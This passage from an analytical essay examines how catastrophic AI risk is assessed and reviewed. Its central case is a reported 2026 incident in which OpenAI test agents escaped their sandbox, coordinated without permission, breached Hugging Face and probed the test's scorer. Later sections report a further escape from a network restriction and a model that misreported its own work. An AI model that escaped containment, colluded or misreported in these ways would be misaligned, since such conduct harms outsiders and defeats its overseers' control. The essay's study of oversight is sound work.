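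Touzet and colleagues focus more on who should do the work. They suggest that developers build detailed scenarios and estimate their risk, independent experts audit the results, and a regulator compares them with preset limits before allowing a model's release. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain events, such as the aircraft rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a frontier model's behaviour, so Touzet and colleagues also call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe.

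Both methods need numbers that no record contains, so assessors have to ask experts. This is better than leaving the assumptions unstated, but the answers are hard to interpret. If nine out of ten experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the tenth puts it at 1 in 10, the median is 1 in 10,000 but the average is about 1 in 100. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study faced a similar choice with its control rods, and averaged in a way that gave the lower figure. The answers also depend on what a survey counts as a catastrophe and on which experts agree to take part. People who work on AI safety may have chosen the field because they already thought the danger was large, while developers' employees have a financial interest in the technology. Nobody who predicts AI catastrophes can improve their judgement by checking forecasts against outcomes, as weather forecasters can each day.

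### What a thousand successful tests can show

Developers can at least count failures in tests. Suppose a model does nothing dangerous in 1,000 trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because with n trials and no failures the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

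A failure rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need three million trials without a failure. It might be able to run that many trials with short questions, but is very unlikely to with tasks that take an agent several days.

Even the weaker claim requires trials that are independent and representative of real use. Developers often test many variations of the same situation. If the 1,000 trials consist of 50 situations, each worded in 20 ways, and the wording makes no difference, the developer has only 50 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 6%.

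OpenAI had a problem with unrepresentative tests shortly before it learned of the break-in. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that OpenAI employees had been using for long tasks. It failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access to it. The company turned the failures into new tests and found that models which did better on them also behaved more safely in use. It concluded that tests should resemble real use in the kind and length of tasks. Turning failures into tests is a sensible way to deal with those that have already happened, but it gives little information about a failure that nobody has seen.

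The hacking test in July shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved before. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. A safety check based on the other 700 tasks could easily have missed the danger.

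A model's behavior also depends on the software around it. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems in this test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT customers use. A safe result in one setting is therefore weak evidence of safety in another. For example, a model that misbehaves in 0.2% of trials with the customer software has about a one-in-seven chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. If removing that software raised the rate a hundredfold, the model would misbehave in a fifth of its trials.

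### What OpenAI had reviewed before July

OpenAI runs hacking tests to find out how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it needs before release. Safeguards that stop the model from hacking would prevent the tests from measuring this, so the company turns some of them off. It ran the July tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what agents can reach. The agents escaped, communicated with one another without permission and attacked other companies' systems.

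OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. In its technical report on the incident, the company lists the risks that the controls were supposed to address: uncontrolled network activity, connections to forbidden destinations, and difficulty in tracing what a model had done. The controls were therefore meant partly to keep agents away from outsiders, but the company's summary of the incident does not mention any assessment of what agents might do to outsiders if the sandbox failed.

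The written policies didn't clearly fill this gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessment to released models and, in some cases, to models used internally that might circumvent human oversight. OpenAI could have read the provision on internal models to cover the research model behind most of the attack, but the wording doesn't clearly require that. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only once a model reaches the critical level. OpenAI relies partly on hacking tests to determine whether a model has reached that level, so the riskiest moment may come before the company knows which rules apply.

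Before the incident, OpenAI used software to check many models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce while working, for signs of misbehaviour. It concentrated this monitoring on internal use and on the training of frontier models, which it considered the highest-risk work. It had screened out the July tests, in the terms used for reactors, and did not monitor them in this way.

Staff nevertheless saw several warning signs:

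| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent communicating and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | An outage, and signs that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
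| 19 July | An alert about further unusual activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

The main break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but the company improved that monitoring using behaviour it had found in this incident. Better monitoring would also have helped only if somebody had been ready to stop the test, and staff had let it continue after an alert two weeks before the break-in. In early July they fixed the technical faults without understanding why agents were exploiting them, much as BP treated the March 2010 kick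 at Macondo as a question of geology.

### Who investigated

OpenAI led its own investigation, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at its offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

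They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had assumed it would check how they obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version did not. Many agents could already have received a passing score by cheating, so the attack did not benefit them. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. OpenAI found others that declined.

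The investigators had unusually good access. They read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI twice invited them back after they had raised questions or pointed out gaps in the data. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

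OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation, limiting it to events from 26 June to 13 July and reserving the right to remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators said that any removal important to their conclusions was noted in the text. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The report was therefore not designed to explain why staff let the test continue in June, which is the most important question for judging whether the company can manage such risks.

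Wijk and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest that most inquiries leave unstated. METR depends on good relations with developers, and they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. They say this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. The inquiries into Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon answered to a president, and one of the Fukushima inquiries answered to a parliament, so none of them needed the operator's goodwill to be asked to investigate again.

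METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without certain data to see whether its behaviour changes, which would test an explanation in a way that reading transcripts can't.

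OpenAI ran its July tests itself, so it was clearly the operator. When a contractor runs a test, responsibility can be less clear, as it was between BP and Transocean. The nuclear principle that an operator can't delegate its responsibility would keep the developer answerable. That seems right, because the developer supplies the model and decides which safeguards to remove.

### Routine security failure or warning?

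Some of the explanations for the July break-in are ordinary. The agents used passwords that people had left exposed on the internet, and staff failed to follow up an alert. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the cybersecurity firm IANS, emphasised OpenAI's reaction. A Hugging Face employee who helped to write its report on the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Nobody has linked the attack to any deaths or physical damage, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards that are present in the models its customers use. On this view, a company made security mistakes and has since fixed them, and the incident adds no new evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

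OpenAI's technical report offers some support for this view, calling the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. But these conditions were not especially rare in the July test. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the company's training had produced agents that seldom gave up. Unauthorised communication had become more common over the course of a training run. The conditions also led to one another, because agents stuck on impossible tasks kept trying and asked other agents for help. Multiplying three small probabilities together would therefore have wrongly treated the conditions as independent, the same mistake as assuming that two diesel generators fail independently.

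In the same week, OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot". Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). An ordinary security team has to keep intruders out and can usually assume that its own software won't attack anyone else.

The incident is still weak evidence about the probability of a catastrophe. To kill large numbers of people, agents would need access to something far more dangerous than a data company's servers and would have to keep going after people tried to stop them. OpenAI stopped the tests soon after the alert on 19 July. The NRC can turn a near miss at a reactor into a probability of core damage because it has an event tree of how the accident could have continued. No developer has a comparable tree with reliable numbers, so nobody can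 say how close the July incident came to anything worse.

It is much stronger evidence about the early steps on such a path. Agents left their permitted environment, cooperated on a large scale and harmed outsiders, and the operator took more than a week to find out. Before July, a sceptical assessor might have considered each of these steps unlikely and screened out every scenario that depended on them, but that would be hard to justify now.

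### Safety cases before training continues

After the incident, OpenAI paused some training and extended its monitoring to all tests and reinforcement learning in which its more capable models use tools. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for completing a task. Staff now have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is a false alarm, and are otherwise expected to pause the work. This rule would have put pressure on the person on call on 27 June to justify continuing the test.

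On 20 September the new safeguards failed when a model in training got past a network restriction and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It responded much faster than in July, but two months of work on containment had still left a gap.

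Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, like those Britain requires for offshore oil installations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment. OpenAI would apply them during training, which makes sense when a model can do harm before anyone deploys it.

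The guidelines call for developers to attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and avoid rewarding models that cheat. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training. The managers in charge of the training would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time.

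Individual vetoes are useful because one doubtful manager can't be outvoted. They add less protection if all the managers read the same document, because they would probably all miss a flaw if the document omitted the evidence of it. The managers also all work for a company that loses money when training stops. In Britain, an offshore operator has to submit its safety case to a regulator, but under OpenAI's guidelines the reviewers would be the company's own managers.

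OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Touzet and colleagues argued in 2025 that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because it isn't meant to find every scenario or estimate how likely each one is. A safety case for the July test might have given convincing reasons to expect the sandbox to hold, without covering what would follow if it didn't. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the proposal would be enough, but thought that full implementation would be "miles ahead of where we are today".

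The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, so they did not apply to hacking tests like the one in July, which are not training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, described a broader system. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research systems. The Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and the board's safety committee oversees them.

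These reviews have already stopped a release. In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more often went beyond what users had authorised. Testers could catch this behaviour because it happened often enough to measure. They would have found it much harder to detect a failure that occurs once in a million tasks.

By December OpenAI was proposing common limits on capability that would apply to its competitors too, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Each developer would have to prove that its safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds a limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and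 that the measure misses some improvements in reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal software. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

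## Laws and pledges on who reviews catastrophic AI risk

Someone would have to enforce OpenAI's proposed limits, and governments have so far given themselves few powers to do so. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have laws on catastrophic AI risk, and all four leave the first assessment to the developer, as nuclear rules leave it to a reactor's operator. The laws differ mainly in who checks the developer's work. The table shows the position in December 2026. It also covers the United Kingdom, which has no such law, and a voluntary accord that six American companies signed at the White House.

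| Regime | What counts as catastrophic | Who assesses | Who checks | Testing and internal use | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk", with no fixed number of deaths | Developer | European Commission | Mostly outside the Act before release | Commission, for released models |
| California SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Developer | No routine check; the state receives summaries | Internal use covered, testing less clearly | No express power; fines only |
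| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Developer | No routine check; a state office receives reports | Much as in California | No express power; fines only |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Developer | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Much as in California | No express power; fines only |
| White House accord | No legal definition | Company | Outside auditor or evaluator | General pledge to monitor systems | Company |
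| United Kingdom | No thresholds set | Developer, voluntarily | AI Security Institute, if given access | By agreement only | No specific power |

### Disclosure laws in three American states

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow the same pattern, and Illinois then became the third state with such a law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two.

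The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. California's definition also covers property damage above $1 billion, but it requires the harm to come from a single incident of a specified kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

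Under SB 53, the developer has to judge in advance which catastrophes are "foreseeable". The American environmental rule of 1986 used the same word but specified that it included low-probability catastrophes, which SB 53 does not do. A developer could in good faith consider an AI model's escape from its test environment too far-fetched to assess, much as Japan's disaster council left out earthquakes that had no precedent.

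The reporting rules have a similar weakness, because they can miss near misses. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law has a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only where this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. The NRC's precursor programme, by contrast, studies events in which no core melted. Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, but a short deadline doesn't help if a near miss falls outside the definition of a reportable incident.

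Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year. It is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028. According to the law firm Akerman, they will check whether a developer complies with the safety policies it has disclosed. The bill passed 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

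It is useful to check whether a company follows its own policy, since a company under commercial pressure may quietly ignore it. But an auditor who visited OpenAI before July could have found it fully compliant with its policy, because that policy dealt mainly with public releases. The invented power station was in the same position when it met the flood rule. An auditor would find the missing scenario only by asking whether the policy covers the right dangers, which the Illinois law does not clearly require.

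Only the Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. None of the three states expressly lets an official halt a test or a release. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act dropped the ban.

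Two other Californian measures from 2026 concern reviewers. SB 813 covers private organisations that would verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 covers AI auditors. In their 2025 drafts, SB 813 would have let the state designate these organisations, and AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence. Neither draft required developers to have their models checked, so the bills would have improved the supply of reviewers without creating much demand for them.

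### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act covers "systemic risk", which includes large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, developers have had to evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

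A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Developers who sign it must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. Because the list is fixed, a developer can't leave out loss of control on the grounds that it seems improbable. The duty to look further should make it less likely that every developer considers only those four.

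Signatories send their assessments to the Commission's AI Office and normally must also use independent outside evaluators. They can skip the outside evaluators if the model is as safe as one that has already passed, or if they have searched and found nobody qualified. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

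The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion, 500 times the Illinois maximum.

However, the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Signatories of the code agree to assess risks during development, but the Commission cannot recall a model that is still in the laboratory. The Act probably didn't apply to the unreleased model behind most of the July attack.

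### Britain's ten gaps

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests frontier models for the government. It has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, examines whether AISI is enough. It praises the institute's expertise but points out that it is not a regulator and relies on voluntary cooperation. A developer can decline to show AISI a model before release, keep quiet about an incident, or release a model that the institute considers less safe than the company does.

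The committee identified ten gaps. Britain has no definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds, no legal power to obtain access to models, and no independent verification of developers' safety claims. Controls on training, testing and internal use are insufficient. Developers don't have to produce safety evidence before a release or report incidents, and no authority can restrict or halt deployment. Safeguards are too weak for models that can't be recalled once copied. Routes to compensation are inadequate, and whistleblowers have insufficient protection.

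Developers told the MPs that they would not release an unsafe model. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training and testing and prohibit deployment. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. This is the only proposal here that would clearly have allowed an official to stop OpenAI's July test, had it taken place in Britain. The new regulator would still need its own experts, because without them it would have to rely on AISI's judgment of the models.

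The government has not committed to this. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to look at the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for developers to report incidents and let independent experts assess how well they manage risk. So far he has asked companies to cooperate and offered them AISI's help, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

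### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The United States has no federal law like those of the three states, but on 29 September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, which carries no fines for companies that break it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

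Earlier that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would use them. An embedded evaluator can read the company's alerts and talk to the people who handled them, while an ordinary outside tester gets a finished model and a deadline for testing it.

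Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that on 5 October both companies were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Ten days later Anthropic announced an agreement with METR, the organisation that had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November.

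| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six people | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Nearly the access of an employee; Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
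| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce, six weeks | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models remain off limits to METR. METR may publicly dispute a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These are better terms than METR had at OpenAI in August, when OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover.

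OpenAI's agreements are narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise, because the projects are short and OpenAI limits whom the evaluators can talk to. None of the four evaluators is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said this structure would make it easy for the company to hide things.

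Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But regulators send bank examiners, whom the bank can't choose or remove, while AI developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should be economically and operationally independent, yet its first choice was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties in an open letter.

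Even an evaluator with full access can only advise. If METR had been inside OpenAI on 27 June, when staff let the hacking test continue after an alert, it could have objected, but OpenAI would have made the decision. The objection might still have mattered, because METR could have published it later.

### Insurers as reviewers

If a developer had to buy liability insurance, the insurer would have a financial reason to review the developer's risks. Before covering a hacking test, it might ask who reads the alerts at night and what the AI agents could reach if they escaped. It could charge more if the answers were poor, or refuse cover until they improved.

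In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurance reduces harm. Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard, so the insurer's checks must prevent more harm than this carelessness causes. Insurers have enforced private safety codes and paid for safety research. They have also set prices too low to win customers and encouraged policyholders to meet requirements only on paper.

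Trout thinks insurers could help most with catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers. A developer may lose subscribers if its chatbot gives bad advice, but the victims of an escaped AI agent may never have been its customers. A developer also can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, a problem that also limits liability for oil spills. Its managers may be overconfident too, because the industry is young and has many start-ups.

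Trout does not expect the right kind of insurance to emerge on its own, because ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes. He would require developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, ideally through a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each member would pay part of the cost of another's disaster, so each would have a reason to insist that the others maintain good safety. He would bar developers from using a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, since the risk would then stay inside the company. Trout works for a firm that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the article.

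This insurance is hard to price. Suppose six developers have each operated for three years without causing a catastrophe. From those 18 developer-years, an insurer could conclude with 95% confidence only that each developer's risk is below about 15% a year. If a catastrophe would cost $50 billion, the fair premium could be anywhere from almost nothing to $7.7 billion a year. A mutual would also need enough money to pay a claim. If six members each contributed $1 billion a year, collecting $50 billion would take more than eight years, and a catastrophe could happen before then.

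Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government require insurers to estimate their losses from the most severe AI risks, as it has for years with hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers might, for instance, have to estimate what they would pay if AI agents shut down a regional power grid for two weeks. They would learn which policies covered the damage and whether the simultaneous claims would make some insurers fail, which would be a common-cause failure.

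This would help insurers estimate the size of the loss much more than its probability. If they agreed on a loss of $50 billion, a chance of 1 in 100 a year would justify a premium of $500 million, and a chance of 1 in 10,000 would justify $5 million. Terrorism analysts at least have past attacks to study, but the estimate for AI would depend on the same expert opinions that make probabilistic risk assessment hard to adapt.

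The questions an insurer asks may therefore be more useful than the price it charges. In the magazine that published Carpenter's article, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that auditors chosen by developers have a conflict of interest, and that under compulsory insurance, insurers would risk their own capital on their assessments. The benefit depends on the policy's limit, because an insurer with a low limit, like an oil company with capped liability, has little reason to study the largest losses.

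### The first lawsuits over loss of control

Liability can also bring in judges and state lawyers as reviewers. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

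A California law in force since January makes that easier to argue. Under the law, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a developer can't defend itself by saying that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST may have more trouble showing that it was a victim, since the agents attacked another organisation. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports LASST's claim that it had to divert resources to educate regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

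The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that Florida's Attorney General asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. If the court agreed, a judge would be responsible for something like a licensing system. The judges in the collider cases avoided ruling on the physics, and a judge in Florida would find it no easier to decide which guardrails are adequate.

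California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He claims that the company broke the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safety, and that its testing is a public nuisance. He says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

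The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told the state's investigators of more than 80 (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. Bonta had subpoenaed OpenAI in October, and if the figures are right, his investigation produced information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over documents that an embedded evaluator has to negotiate for.

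The fines would matter little, since California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of two defendants, the fines would total $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. The day after the filing, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported that no court had ruled on the claims.

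A lawsuit normally begins after something has gone wrong. This suits frequent, moderate harms, because courts can correct a company before it does anything worse. The July attack may be such a case. But if a developer has never lost control of a model, a court has little to examine.

### Objections to compulsory review

Companies may have to spend heavily on compliance, particularly if each American state writes its own rules. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. The overlap between the three state laws reduces this cost, and the revenue threshold spares small developers the heaviest duties. If a thorough audit costs $10 million a year and a dozen developers need one, the audits would be worth their combined $120 million a year if they prevented one $50 billion catastrophe every 400 years or so. No one can show that they would, but the sum is small for an industry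 of this size, and delays could cost developers much more than the auditors' fees.

The shortage of experts is harder to address. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". They would get as much information as employees do and spend most of their time keeping up with it. Governments compete for the same people, and many of AISI's staff took a pay cut to join. AISI's American counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

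The experts also lack good methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the settings where researchers obtained them. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex. If a law required every developer to pass such tests, the public might overestimate what a pass shows.

An ordinary security auditor could have found much of what went wrong in July by asking who had the authority to stop a test and whether anyone had tried to break out of the sandbox before the agents did. Such auditors far outnumber specialists in the behaviour of neural networks. Compulsory review could start with these questions while researchers improve the tests.

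Developers also worry about the timing of reviews. A yearly audit may come eleven months after a model has changed, while making every model wait for approval could delay useful products and help foreign competitors. President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority and rejects international guardrails. Embedded evaluators avoid part of the delay because they work alongside the developer, as the NRC's outside committee now works alongside the agency's staff. Developers may also be able to accept some delay. On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic would postpone the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen the model's safety. Burnham hopes to deal with foreign competition through a G20 agreement in November 2027, but a law in one country would have to work without it until then.

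Finally, critics say that such laws address speculative harms. In 2024 the chair of a House of Lords committee warned the British government not to miss opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks", as Silicon UK reported. AI agents have since escaped from tests and attacked outsiders, so that part of the danger is no longer far off. A catastrophe that kills many people may still be improbable, and critics can reasonably fear that reviewers who must consider every imaginable disaster will never finish. American agencies made the same complaint about worst-case analysis in the 1980s.

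A law could limit the task by requiring developers to start from failures that have already happened and work out what each could lead to. For the July test, this would have meant starting from the agent that reached the internet without permission in late May and asking what 1,200 such agents might do.
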